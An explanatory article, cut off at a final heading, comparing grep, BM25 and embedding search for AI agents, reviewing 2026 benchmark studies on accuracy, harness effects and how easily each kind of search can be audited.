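# Lexical tools and embedding search in AI agents: accuracy and ease of auditing

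## What are the two kinds of search, and what does it mean to audit them?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, requesting an action, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Anthropic's September 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses nearly the same definition. Agents often have to use search tools to find evidence in source code, company documents or past conversations before they can act. Lexical search matches the words or character patterns of a query against the text. Embedding search, also called dense or vector retrieval, uses a trained model to turn the query and the text into vectors (long lists of numbers that represent meaning) and returns the text whose vectors are closest to the query's.

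Several agent makers have chosen lexical tools over embedding search, and some argue that this makes an agent easier to audit. They say an auditor, meaning a person or AI monitor who examines the agent's work, can more easily tell why the agent found or missed a piece of evidence. Researchers have tested the accuracy of both kinds of search many times, but the claim about auditing rests mostly on reasoning about how the tools work.

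### An agent looks for a refund rule

Suppose a customer writes to a shop to ask for their money back on headphones that arrived five weeks ago and are still sealed in the box. The shop's support agent can search a few thousand policies, help articles, reply templates and old tickets. One sentence in the returns policy allows "reimbursement" for unopened goods within 45 days of delivery, but the word "refund" appears nowhere in that file.

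The agent searches for "refund" and gets 300 lines from old tickets, none of which states the rule. It tries "money back" and finds an outdated marketing page with a 30-day refund period. Then it lists the folders, searches the one containing policies for "days", opens the returns policy and approves the request. If it had stopped at the marketing page, it would have turned the customer down and could have cited that page as its source.

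The harness is the software around the model that sets its prompt, runs the tool calls and controls how the results are presented. In AI Engineer's *Claude Agent SDK [Full Workshop]* (2025), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic also includes file access, memory and the shortening of long histories. The harness can keep a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing agents, also calls this record a "transcript" or "trace".

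That guide also includes a refund case. Its sample test for a support agent checks, among other things, that the reply is grounded in what the agent's policy lookup returned. An answer is grounded when its stated facts appear in text that the agent retrieved or read. Grounding is worth checking, but it doesn't show that the search was good, since a refusal based on the old marketing page would be grounded but still wrong.

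### How the tools find text

Grep is a command that searches files line by line and returns every line that matches a given string or pattern, whether or not the line is relevant. One pattern can match several variants, such as "refund", "refunds" and "reimbursement", but somebody has to think of them first. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) points out that grep returns nothing if the agent never guesses a distinctive string from the relevant passage. This is vocabulary mismatch, where the relevant text uses different words from the query. Common strings cause the opposite problem. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) warns that a search for a common function name can return thousands of matches, and the agent then fills its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, by opening files to see which ones matter.

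Researchers use the name "grep" a little loosely. The tool Sen and colleagues gave their agents matched patterns as grep does, but it also scored results by number of matches, which ordinary grep does not do.

BM25 is a formula that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, giving rare words more weight. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) describes the usual procedure for such a search. The software cleans up the documents in advance and builds an index of which words occur where. At search time it splits the query into words, looks them up and sorts the documents by score. In the shop's files, the query "refund unopened headphones" could bring up the returns policy even if the policy never mentions refunds, because it contains the rare word "unopened". However, BM25 cannot connect "refund" with "reimbursement".

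Embedding search can make that connection. It needs more preparation:

1. Software cuts each document into chunks, often a paragraph or a fixed number of characters long.
2. An embedding model, trained so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, converts each chunk into a vector.
3. The system stores the vectors in an index.
4. When a query arrives, the same model converts it into a vector, and the system returns the top-k, the k chunks whose vectors lie closest to it.

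Each step can lose information. A chunk may hold a rule without the heading that limits it to sale items. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) measured this problem in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. The header giving a figure's unit stood a median of 13 lines above the figure, so a chunk could easily contain a number without showing whether it was in lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million). A chunker that copied such headers into every chunk supplied nearly all of the missing units, but many chunks still lacked their fiscal year. Because k is fixed, the tool also returns the same amount of text whether the answer takes one line or forty pages. And many systems save time by using an approximate method that doesn't compare the query with every vector. This gives up some recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, because the search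 can miss a chunk whose vector was close enough to be returned.

Hybrid search combines lexical and embedding search. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, merges the two ranked lists by each document's position in them, so it doesn't have to compare two incompatible kinds of score. A system may also use another model to rerank the merged list. Sen and colleagues point out that an agent can create its own hybrid when the harness offers both tools and the model chooses between them for each query.

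People often discuss embedding search as part of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A basic RAG system searches once and pastes the top chunks into the prompt before the model answers. An agent with an embedding tool can search again after a poor result, just as an agent with grep can. Comparing a grep agent with a basic RAG system therefore changes both the kind of search and the number of tries.

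Lexical tools also differ in whether they need an index. BM25 normally relies on one that somebody has to keep up to date, while grep reads the files as they are.

### Four auditing jobs

Auditing a search can mean rerunning it, explaining why it returned a document, explaining why it didn't return a known document, or estimating how much evidence is missing without anyone having noticed. A tool that makes one of these four jobs easy may not help much with another.

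A search is replayable if someone can run it again on the same data and get the same result. Tamang and colleagues built their lexical search tool, READ, around this property. Each operation depends only on the document and the arguments of the call, so anyone who has both can repeat the chain of evidence. Grep searches are also replayable if someone has kept the files unchanged. An agent that searches live files always sees the latest version, but repeating last month's search may give a different result today. Software teams can usually go back to an old version of their code, but a company's shared drive may not keep old versions.

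An operator can also replay an embedding search, given the original query, the index, the settings and the exact version of the embedding model. This is harder when an outside provider runs the model, because, as Tamang and colleagues note, such services can change over time without their users knowing. With either tool, replaying a search may not show what the agent would do if it ran again. Anthropic's testing guide says that agents behave differently from one run to the next, so an auditor might confirm exactly what a search for "refund" returned, then run the agent again and see it start by searching for "returns policy".

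Grep looks best when an auditor needs to explain why a document came back, because the complete explanation is that the line contains the string. With BM25, the auditor can list the matching words and work out how much each added to the score. An embedding search gives a similarity score, a single number that measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A reader who sees that "money back" and "reimbursement" are related is still guessing that this affected the score. Tamang and colleagues object to embedding search partly for this reason.

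Explaining why the agent missed a document that the auditor knows about is often more pressing. Suppose the shop's manager has the returns policy and wants to know why the agent quoted the marketing page instead. The search may not have returned the policy. It may have returned it, but the harness cut the list short or saved the results to a file that the agent didn't open (Sen and colleagues tested an arrangement of this kind). Or the agent may have read the policy and ignored it. A full trajectory can help the auditor tell these cases apart, whichever search tool the agent used.

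If the fault does lie in the search, a grep search is quick to check. The policy doesn't contain "refund", so a search for that word could not find it. With embedding search, the auditor can look up the policy's rank and learn, for instance, that it came fourteenth when the tool returned ten chunks, but it is much harder to say why the other thirteen scored higher. This is Tamang and colleagues' main complaint about auditing top-k search. They say one can check whether an answer appears in the retrieved chunks but not question why competing chunks were left out.

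The auditor can tell from the grep command that the search failed because the agent used the wrong word, but not why the language model never tried "reimbursement". The model's recorded reasoning may help explain that.

Estimating unknown misses is a different problem because the auditor has no particular document to ask about. Calculating recall requires knowing how many relevant documents exist, but a trajectory lists only those the agent came across. An empty grep result shows that a string is absent from the files searched, but those files may still discuss the subject in other words. A top-k list is no better, since it can fill all ten places even when the collection holds nothing relevant. Benchmark makers get around this by marking gold documents, those containing the evidence for an answer, before the test begins. The shop has no such list for its own files, and even a perfectly replayable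 search would not provide one.

### Where the claim came from

The best-known switch from embeddings to grep was in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created it, explained the decision in *Claude Code*, a May 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. Very early versions used RAG with an off-the-shelf embedding model, which he said worked "pretty well". The team tried several other search tools and settled on letting the model search for itself with grep and with glob, which finds files by name.

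Cherny's first reason was that agentic search outperformed everything else "by a lot". Asked on which benchmark, Cherny said there were some internal ones but that the judgement was "mostly vibes". The other reasons were that an index gets out of sync with the code and that it has to be stored somewhere, which is a security risk if an outside provider holds it and gets hacked. However, each agentic search takes more time and uses more tokens, the fragments of text that models process. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, reproduces a slide with a shorter written reply in which Cherny also says that early Claude Code had a local vector database and that agentic search worked better.

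Ease of auditing was not among these reasons, though auditing had come up a couple of minutes earlier in the interview, in a discussion of agents' memory. Swyx, one of the hosts, liked the idea of limiting what a tool knows, partly to be able to audit it. Cherny wondered whether research into the inner workings of models might one day make the model itself easier to audit.

Anthropic's later explanations focus on stale indexes. The company's May 2026 article on large codebases describes an embedding index that returns a function the team renamed two weeks earlier, with no sign that the result is out of date. This is fairly close to an argument about auditing, since a hidden mismatch between index and code would mislead an auditor as well as the agent. But it applies to any index that nobody has refreshed, including a BM25 index.

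Other makers of coding agents gave similar reasons. Cline, whose coding agent also has no index, cites code quality, security and reliability. In jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*, from September 2025, Colin Flaherty, formerly of the coding company Augment, explained that his team found grep and the file-finding command find sufficient for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, because the agent kept trying until something worked. The benefits listed there are simpler repeated searching, easier token budgeting, less infrastructure and recovery from failed searches. Flaherty still recommended embeddings for large codebases and for loosely structured material such as Slack messages, which is closer to what a support agent searches.

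The explicit claim about debugging comes from Vercel, a cloud company whose products include the isolated environments in which such agents can run. In *Build knowledge agents without embeddings*, a post on Vercel's community forum dated 20 March, Avendaño (2026) linked to the company's article of the same name. Vercel's template for these agents, *Chat SDK Knowledge Agent*, searches documents with grep, find and cat (which prints a file) instead of embeddings. Vercel describes the results as "deterministic, explainable, and instant". The chat window shows which files the agent is reading, which commands it is running and how long each step takes. Vercel's *Filesystem Agents*, a course on building an agent that searches call transcripts, lists "debuggability" as a benefit of the design because, after a failure, the developer can see every command the agent ran and every file it read.

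The template makes it easier to rerun a search because it copies its sources into a GitHub repository, where old versions can remain available, and searches that copy. But the copy can fall behind the originals between updates, so dropping embeddings has not removed the problem of stale data here.

Vercel presents its other claims as a description of the design. Neither the template page nor the course reports a test of whether developers find faults faster or more reliably with grep than with embedding search. Part of the benefit also comes from displaying the commands rather than from using grep. Another Vercel guide calls the list of commands a "window into the agent's reasoning", then suggests embedding search as a possible addition to the same app. The app could record each embedding search just as openly, showing the query and the chunks it returned. That record would not explain why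 those chunks scored higher than the others, which is the only point on which the choice of search tool makes a difference.

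## Do agents answer better with grep or with embedding search?

Boris Cherny based his judgement that agentic search beat embedding search in Claude Code mostly on impressions. Two studies from May 2026 measured how the two approaches compare. Sen and colleagues found in their main experiment that agents usually answered more questions correctly with grep than with embedding search. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for agents that could search raw files with any shell command, meaning any command typed at a computer's text prompt.

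However, both studies changed more than the search tool. Later experiments on code that changed only the search tool found little difference or an advantage for embeddings. In tests on large document collections, the best agents had both kinds of search.

### Searching past conversations

The LongMemEval benchmark tests whether a chat assistant can answer questions about a long history of conversations. Each question has its own history, in which one or more conversations contain the necessary facts and the rest are distractors. Some questions are about a preference the user mentioned once, while others require the assistant to combine facts from several conversations, notice that a fact has changed or work out how much time passed between two events. Sen and colleagues used 116 of these questions, with histories of 39 to 66 conversations each.

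They tested ten combinations of five models and four harnesses. Their own harness, Chronos, ran all five models, while Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI ran models from their own makers. For each combination, they allowed either grep or embedding search and delivered the results either inline, as text in the conversation, or in a file that the agent had to open or search. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o marked correct.

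| Harness | Model | Embedding, inline | Grep, inline | Embedding, file | Grep, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Chronos | GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| Chronos | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Chronos | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Chronos | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
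| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 37.1 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |

With inline results, grep scored higher than embedding search in all ten combinations. Its lead averaged 11.3 points and ranged from 1.7 points (two questions) for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 23.3 points (27 questions) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Chronos. With results in files, each tool scored higher in five combinations, and the average difference was 0.1 points.

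GPT-5.4 in Codex had the sharpest fall in its grep score, from 93.1% to 55.2%, when the results went into files, although the conversations and the search tool stayed the same. Sen and colleagues suggest that some agents can't reliably open, read and use a results file. A wrong answer from such a run could look like a failed search even though the search had found the evidence.

The team thinks grep did well with inline results because many LongMemEval answers depend on exact dates, counts and phrases. An embedding search may return passages on the same topic that don't contain the answer. This is only a hypothesis, since the team did not analyse the agents' queries or the text each search returned. They reported scores by question type only for grep runs in Chronos, so we can't tell on which types grep beat embedding search.

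The team's data preparation may also have helped grep. They extracted dates and time spans from the conversations and stored them in a standard form as extra records, which both tools could search. They did this to test searching rather than reasoning about time, but standardised dates are also easy strings to match.

### Weaknesses in the conversation test

The "grep-only" runs in Chronos included some embedding search, because Chronos gave the agent the top 15 results of an embedding search before the agent made its first search. An agent limited to grep could then add lexical results to these, so half of the ten comparisons were between a kind of hybrid and embedding search alone. Sen and colleagues describe no such initial results in the three command-line harnesses, where grep still led by 1.7 to 19.9 points with inline results.

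Delivering results in files also mixed the two tools, because Chronos gave its agents grep to search those files. An agent limited to embedding search could therefore use grep on whatever that search had returned.

A more serious problem is that many scores that should be close in the study's first and second experiments are not. In the second experiment, the team kept the conversations that contained the answers and varied the number of distractors, using histories of 5, 10, 20 or 30 conversations and then the full history. The full-history runs used the same questions, models, harnesses and inline delivery as the first experiment. With grep in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55.2% and 81.9%.

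These differences are large enough to change which tool scores higher. The second experiment has full-history scores for both tools in nine of the ten combinations. Embedding search wins five of those nine, whereas grep won all nine in the first experiment. Grep's 23.3-point lead with Flash-Lite in Chronos shrinks to 5.6 points because the embedding score rises from 62.9% to 83.6%. Grep still averages about 5 points more across the nine, but without the two Claude models in Claude Code, embedding search is ahead by about 3 points.

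Sen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Agents' scores vary between runs, but a 27-point gap on 116 questions seems too large to be explained by that variation alone. Some of the second experiment's grep scores, such as 78.1%, don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 116, so they may be averages of several runs.

The second experiment doesn't support a simple rule about how the amount of distracting text affects the comparison either. With the shortest histories, embedding search led for four of the five models in Chronos and tied for the fifth. As the histories grew, grep caught up for some models but not for others. The team chose new distractors for each length, so changes in scores between lengths may partly reflect how difficult those distractors were.

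The results show only that grep can match or beat embedding search on questions about past conversations, and that the outcome depends heavily on the harness. Sen and colleagues do not claim that grep is better in general, and they say embeddings may do better where the evidence rarely contains the exact words of the query.

### Searching 100,000 documents from the command line

Li and colleagues tested a larger and harder kind of search, using BrowseComp-Plus. The benchmark has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), and people have verified which documents contain the evidence. Questions usually combine several obscure clues, and the documents average about 5,200 words. A model can seldom answer from memory. In *CORE* (2026), Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model built for research tasks, got 4.58% right without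 tools.

In one question, Li and colleagues' agent had to name the club that a player on the losing side of a football match belonged to at the time. The clues were the 1-0 score, a crowd of fewer than 35,000, details about the referees and substitutions, and an interview in which the scorer credited "technique" rather than power. The agent's first breakthrough came from a file name rather than from grep or an embedding search. It listed a folder of ESPN pages and found a file named after England's win over Belgium in June 1990. It then read the match report, opened a Guardian article in which the England players recalled the game, and checked the Belgian players' birth dates in Wikipedia. It took 80 turns to reach the answer, Auxerre.

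In what Li and colleagues call direct corpus interaction, the agent searches the raw files with grep, short scripts, and commands that list and read files. It uses no index or embedding model. It can also combine commands, for example to find every line that contains one word and keep only those that also contain another.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy on all 830 questions rose from 69.0% with an embedding search tool to 80.0% with the shell, while the estimated cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The shell agent correctly answered 176 questions that the embedding agent got wrong, and the reverse happened 76 times. (These counts imply a gap of 12 points rather than 11.)

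The team then compared four sets of tools on 100 of the questions, using the cheaper GPT-5.4 nano.

| Tools | Correct | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32% | 19 | $0.053 |
| Embedding search | 45% | 18 | $0.050 |
| Grep and file reading | 61% | 19 | $0.036 |
| Full shell | 73% | 35 | $0.102 |

Grep and file reading beat embedding search by 16 points, with about the same number of calls and at a lower cost. The full shell added another 12 points but nearly tripled the cost. Its benefit seems to come from narrowing searches step by step. More than half of the agent's shell commands were searches that limited the number of lines returned, and another fifth chained searches together. The agent almost never printed a whole file with a shell command.

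Li and colleagues also report much larger gains on other benchmarks, but these are weaker evidence about search tools. On six sets of factual questions, the shell agent averaged 83.0% and the best embedding agent averaged 52.3%. The shell agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the embedding agent used a specially trained model with 14 billion parameters, so the difference between the models also contributed to the gap.

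### How much of the gain comes from the harness?

The 11-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus has a similar problem, even though both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues ran the embedding agent in the benchmark's official pipeline and the shell agent in Claude Code, so the agents differed not only in their search tools but also in their prompts, how they managed long histories and how they read documents.

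The last of these may matter most. *DR-DCI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official search tool returns five results and cuts each to 512 tokens, less than a tenth of the average document's length in this collection. A shell agent can open the file and search the rest. A harness could let an embedding agent open documents too, so this ability doesn't depend on avoiding embeddings.

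It also affects how to read Li and colleagues' analysis of the 176 questions that only the shell agent got right. The embedding agent had found none of the gold documents for 34 of these questions, some for 83 and all for 59. Li and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was using evidence rather than finding it. But they count a document as found when any excerpt from it appears in the trajectory, so for some of those 59 questions the agent may never have seen the sentence it needed.

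*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) indicates how much the harness alone might affect scores. Its new harness let agents search, open a document and find an exact string inside it. Three models using it scored 11.2 to 12.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus than the best published results for the same model and retriever. That is about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained from the shell. The comparison relies on other teams' published scores, and part of the gain may come from the string-finding tool, which is itself lexical.

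In the same study, changing the embedding model raised GPT-OSS-20B's score in the new harness from 48.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the model in Li and colleagues' baseline, to 63.3% with AgentIR-4B, which was trained for search agents. Tongyi-DeepResearch reached 80.7% with AgentIR-4B, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the shell. The two teams used different models to grade the answers, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but an agent using embedding search can clearly score above 70% on this benchmark.

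Smaller harness settings also affect accuracy. Li and colleagues ran their GPT-5.4 nano shell agent on the same 100 questions with five ways of trimming its history, and accuracy ranged from 69% to 77%. Harnesses also affect accuracy outside search benchmarks. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested agents on general assistant tasks and found that a single Claude Opus model's accuracy varied by up to 28 points when only the scaffold, or harness, changed.

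None of this proves that the harness explains all 11 points. To find out, someone would have to run Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code with an embedding tool and the ability to open documents, then replace only the embedding tool with grep.

### Tests that change less at once

Lu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Li's, came closer to such a test. Their system, DR-DCI, lets an agent use embedding search to copy promising documents into a working folder, then examine the folder with shell commands. With GPT-5.4 nano, it answered 82 of 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. When the team blocked searches across the documents in the folder, the score fell to 40, even though the agent could still see the top-ranked results and ran about six times as many embedding searches to compensate.

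An agent with only the shell, in the same basic harness, answered 67. This suggests that searching for strings across many documents helps, apart from any difference between harnesses. However, the agent that scored 40 was a system with an important part removed, and a harness designed for embedding search might have done better. On all 830 questions, adding retrieval to the shell raised accuracy from 62.9% to 71.2% and cut the average time per question from 52 minutes to under two and a half.

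The search method used to fill the folder mattered much less, since replacing embeddings with BM25 lowered the score only from 82 to 80.

*A New Role for Relevance* (July 2026) also found a large gap. On 100 questions with GPT-5.4 mini, an agent limited to embedding search scored 55% and a shell agent scored 78%. The shell score came from another paper, though the two agents managed their histories in similar ways. The embedding agent also saw only the first 512 tokens of each document and often received the same documents again. NVIDIA's NeMo agent, which used the same embedding model but skipped documents it had already shown, scored 64%. NeMo differs in other ways, but its score suggests that part of the 23-point gap came from how the harness handled search results.

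The best agent in that study combined grep with embedding search. An embedding model ranked the documents, grep searched them in that order, and the embedding model then chose which matching passages to show. This agent scored 84% and made about 24 tool calls per question, compared with 99 for the shell agent.

Experiments on code gave different results. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, published in November 2026, Xue, Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent 96 tasks and counted how often it edited exactly the right set of files. With the same language model, success rates differed by no more than about 4 percentage points whether the agent had a shell with grep, a lexical index, an embedding index or software that chose between them. On 30 of the tasks, success rates ranged from 3% to 30% across four setups that used three different language models. The team didn't run the repaired code, so these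 rates show how often the agent found the right files, not how often it fixed the fault.

*Small Agents with Semantic Search* (October 2026) compared grep with colgrep, an embedding search tool that finds code by meaning, in matching versions of a harness for small code-search agents. It trained agents separately for each version with the same procedure. The colgrep agents were better at identifying the right files on both benchmarks and at every stage of training, probably because they could describe what the code does instead of guessing the names a programmer chose.

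Sen and colleagues noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did particularly badly with embedding search in Claude Code, and suggested that weaker models may be worse at refining such searches. The code experiment is evidence against this, at least for very small models. The results may differ because lexical search requires the model to guess the exact words in the text, which is easier for a remembered date than for the name of an unfamiliar function. Training can also help with lexical search. In *GrepSeek* (2026), an agent trained to search with shell commands had the best score on five of eight question-answering benchmarks and a higher overall score than the best embedding agent.

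### Larger collections

The shell agent's advantage on BrowseComp-Plus depended on the size of the collection. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages and reran 100 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the collection doubled to about 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, the agent averaged 122.4 calls, and 20 runs ended at the tool-call limit.

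The final score of 37.5% may be slightly too high. It can't come from 100 questions marked either right or wrong, but it is exactly 30 out of 80. If the team left out the 20 unfinished runs, counting them as failures would lower accuracy to 30%.

Part of the difficulty is that each added document may contain the search string by chance. *A New Role for Relevance* measured this with a million documents. Its embedding model's top 10,000 documents still included nearly all the gold documents, but the agent's grep searches within those 10,000 found a much smaller share of the gold documents than they had in a smaller collection.

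Speed is the other problem. Lu and colleagues found that shell commands exceeded their 30-second limit more often as the collection grew, until a full test was impractical. Their combined system still worked, but its accuracy fell from 80 to 70 out of 100 as the collection grew from 100,000 to 10 million documents.

Li and colleagues did not report an embedding agent's scores on the enlarged collections, so their experiment doesn't establish the size at which embedding search would outperform the shell. A shop with a few thousand policies, articles and tickets is far below the sizes at which they saw the decline, but a large company's document store may not be.

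### More correct answers from fewer documents

Li and colleagues also used two measures of what the agents found along the way. Coverage, a form of recall, is the share of a question's gold documents that appear anywhere in the trajectory. Localization measures how narrowly the agent focused within the gold documents it found.

To calculate localization, the team divides a document into segments of equal length. If the tool shows *a* segments of a document that has *b*, the score is

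1 − log *a* / log *b*.

Showing one segment of a 100-segment document scores 1, showing ten scores 0.5, and showing the whole document scores 0. The team takes the best score for each gold document the agent found and averages these scores.

On the 100 questions with GPT-5.4 nano, the shell agent answered 73% correctly and the embedding agent 45%, even though the shell agent found a smaller share of the gold documents (28.0% on average, compared with 56.7%). The agents found at least one gold document about equally often, in 70% of cases for the shell agent and 74% for the embedding agent. The shell agent's localization score was 48.4 out of 100, compared with 21.7 for the embedding agent.

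Li and colleagues' explanation is that one good document is often enough. Most questions have one to four gold documents, and an agent that finds one can search inside it for a name or date, use that in the next search and check its answer. The embedding agent found more of the evidence but made less use of it.

The localization figures only partly support this. Grep normally prints single lines, and any matching line from a gold document counts, whether or not it helps answer the question, so grep scores well almost automatically. The embedding tool is designed to return a long excerpt, so it scores lower even when the excerpt contains the answer. Coverage even counts documents whose names merely appeared in a file listing.

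The shell agent answered 73 questions correctly but found a gold document for only 70, so it gave at least three correct answers without finding any of the marked evidence. It may have found the same fact in a document that the benchmark's makers hadn't marked, remembered it from training or guessed. *CORE* found that in a variant of BrowseComp-Plus with a different document collection, every agent's recall was much lower than its accuracy, because many documents stated the same facts and an agent needed only one of them.

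A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the search was complete. Benchmarks such as BrowseComp-Plus ask for one short answer, so an agent can stop once it has enough support for that answer, and leaving the other documents unread doesn't lower its score. In other tasks, the unread documents can matter. The shop's agent could read the returns policy and correctly approve the refund for the headphones without finding a separate notice that excludes sale items. Because the headphones weren't on sale, a test would mark its answer correct. But the agent could make the same search for the next customer, whose headphones were on sale, and wrongly approve that refund.

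## Can ranked keyword search match embeddings, and when does it fall short?

Li and colleagues tested a GPT-5.4 nano agent with four sets of tools on BrowseComp-Plus, and it did worst with BM25. But BM25 did almost as well as embeddings when Lu and colleagues used search only to fill a working folder.

Other 2026 studies found that BM25's results depend heavily on its settings and on the agent using it. With suitable settings and a strong model, BM25 has matched embedding search on several benchmarks. It still does worse when the query shares no distinctive words with the relevant text. Searches that combine the two methods usually do best.

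### BM25 in a new harness

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, asked whether BM25 is good enough for an agent with a capable model. Their harness, Pi-Serini, released in May 2026, has three tools. The first runs a BM25 query, stores up to 1,000 ranked documents and shows the agent excerpts from the top five. The second pages through the stored ranking, and the third opens a document a few hundred lines at a time. The agent must give a short reason for every tool call. It has five minutes per question, but after three and a half minutes the harness blocks the tools and prompts it to answer.

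The benchmark's makers had already released results for agents with a simpler harness, whose only tool returned five documents per search. The table compares some of these results with Pi-Serini's on all 830 questions and the collection of about 100,000 documents.

| Model | Search tool | Harness | Correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25 | Released baseline | 58.3% | $400 |
| GPT-5 | Embedding search | Released baseline | 73.0% | $361 |
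| GPT-5 | BM25 | Pi-Serini | 74.6% | $95 |
| GPT-5.5 | BM25 | Pi-Serini | 83.1% | $292 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | BM25 | Pi-Serini | 69.8% | $247 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | BM25 | Pi-Serini | 68.1% | $29 |

With the same model and the same kind of search, Pi-Serini raised accuracy by 16 points and cut the cost by three quarters. Hsu and colleagues attribute much of the saving to caching, because the harness keeps earlier parts of the conversation unchanged and model providers charge less for text they have already processed.

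GPT-5 with BM25 in Pi-Serini also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with embedding search in the old harness. However, the team never tested embedding search inside Pi-Serini, where GPT-5 could also have paged through results and opened documents. Its embedding search score would probably have improved. *CORE* describes a November 2026 harness that finds passages by embedding search, reranks them and shows the agent only the best snippet from each. This harness was more accurate than two others with all three models and on all three benchmarks tested. In *RepoNav* (2026), a code agent identified the right functions more often when it saw search results organised by file instead of as separate snippets, with the same embedding index and language model. The gain was 4 points on one measure and 5.6 on another.

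### Settings for long documents

Two settings control how BM25 scores a document. For each word in the query, BM25 adds

IDF × *f* / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

to the document's score. IDF is a weight that is higher for rarer words, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *L* is the document's length divided by the average length. (Some versions also multiply by a constant, which doesn't change the order.) The setting *k*₁ controls how much repeated occurrences add, and *b* controls how far the formula penalises long documents.

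Anserini, the search software behind Pi-Serini, sets *k*₁ to 0.9 and *b* to 0.4 by default. With these defaults, a word that occurs ten times in a document of average length adds only 1.7 times as much to the score as it would if it occurred once. Hsu and colleagues increased *k*₁ to 25, which makes it 7.4 times as much. They also raised *b* to 1, so a document twice as long needs twice as many occurrences for the same score. These settings suit BrowseComp-Plus, where a document of several thousand words can easily mention something in passing.

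On 100 questions with GPT-5.4, the new settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. The searches returned 95.7% of the evidence documents, up from 84.6%.

The gain may be smaller elsewhere because the team chose the settings by trying many combinations on 100 of the benchmark's own questions. GPT-5.4 with the same settings scored 73.3% on all 830 questions, so the 100 in the accuracy test were probably easier than average. Tuning also requires questions whose relevant documents are already labeled.

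The team then varied how many documents each search returned. GPT-5.4's searches found 70.5% of the evidence documents when each returned five documents, 86.2% with 100, and 95.8% with 1,000. But the share of evidence documents whose excerpts the agent saw barely changed, peaking at 74.7% with 50 documents per search, so a longer list helps only if the agent looks further down it.

### Where the evidence drops out

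Pi-Serini's log makes this difference visible by recording four sets of documents for each question:

- **Surfaced** documents appeared anywhere in the results of a search, including the part that the harness stored without showing it.
- **Previewed** documents had an excerpt shown to the agent.
- **Opened** documents were ones the agent chose to read.
- **Cited** documents appeared as sources in the final answer.

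Hsu and colleagues combined the last two sets when they reported recall. The figures below are for evidence documents, the ones needed to answer a question, which number about six on average. (BrowseComp-Plus reserves the word "gold" for a smaller group, about three per question, that also contain the final answer.)

| Model | Surfaced | Previewed | Opened or cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% |
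| GPT-5 | 90.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 43.3% | 30.4% |

GPT-5.5 neither opened nor cited about 41% of the evidence documents. Its searches missed only about 5%, so by this count most of the losses came after retrieval. Hsu and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend more on helping agents recognise useful evidence than on improving search.

That conclusion depends on a generous definition of "surfaced". Each search could return 1% of the collection, and GPT-5.5 ran 13.5 searches per question. A document ranked 900th counts as surfaced, even though the agent would have to go through about 90 pages of results to see it. GPT-5.5 used the paging tool less than once per question. Many of the documents it never previewed were therefore probably too far down the list, which is partly a fault of the ranking.

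The definition also affects the comparison with embeddings. The released GPT-5 agent with embedding search found 79.0% of the evidence documents and saw text from each one it found. In Pi-Serini, GPT-5 previewed 62.7% of the evidence documents. The embedding agent saw more of the evidence but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared embedding search with a shell.

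An auditor who knows which document the agent missed can use the log to see how far it got.

### Following the wrong lead

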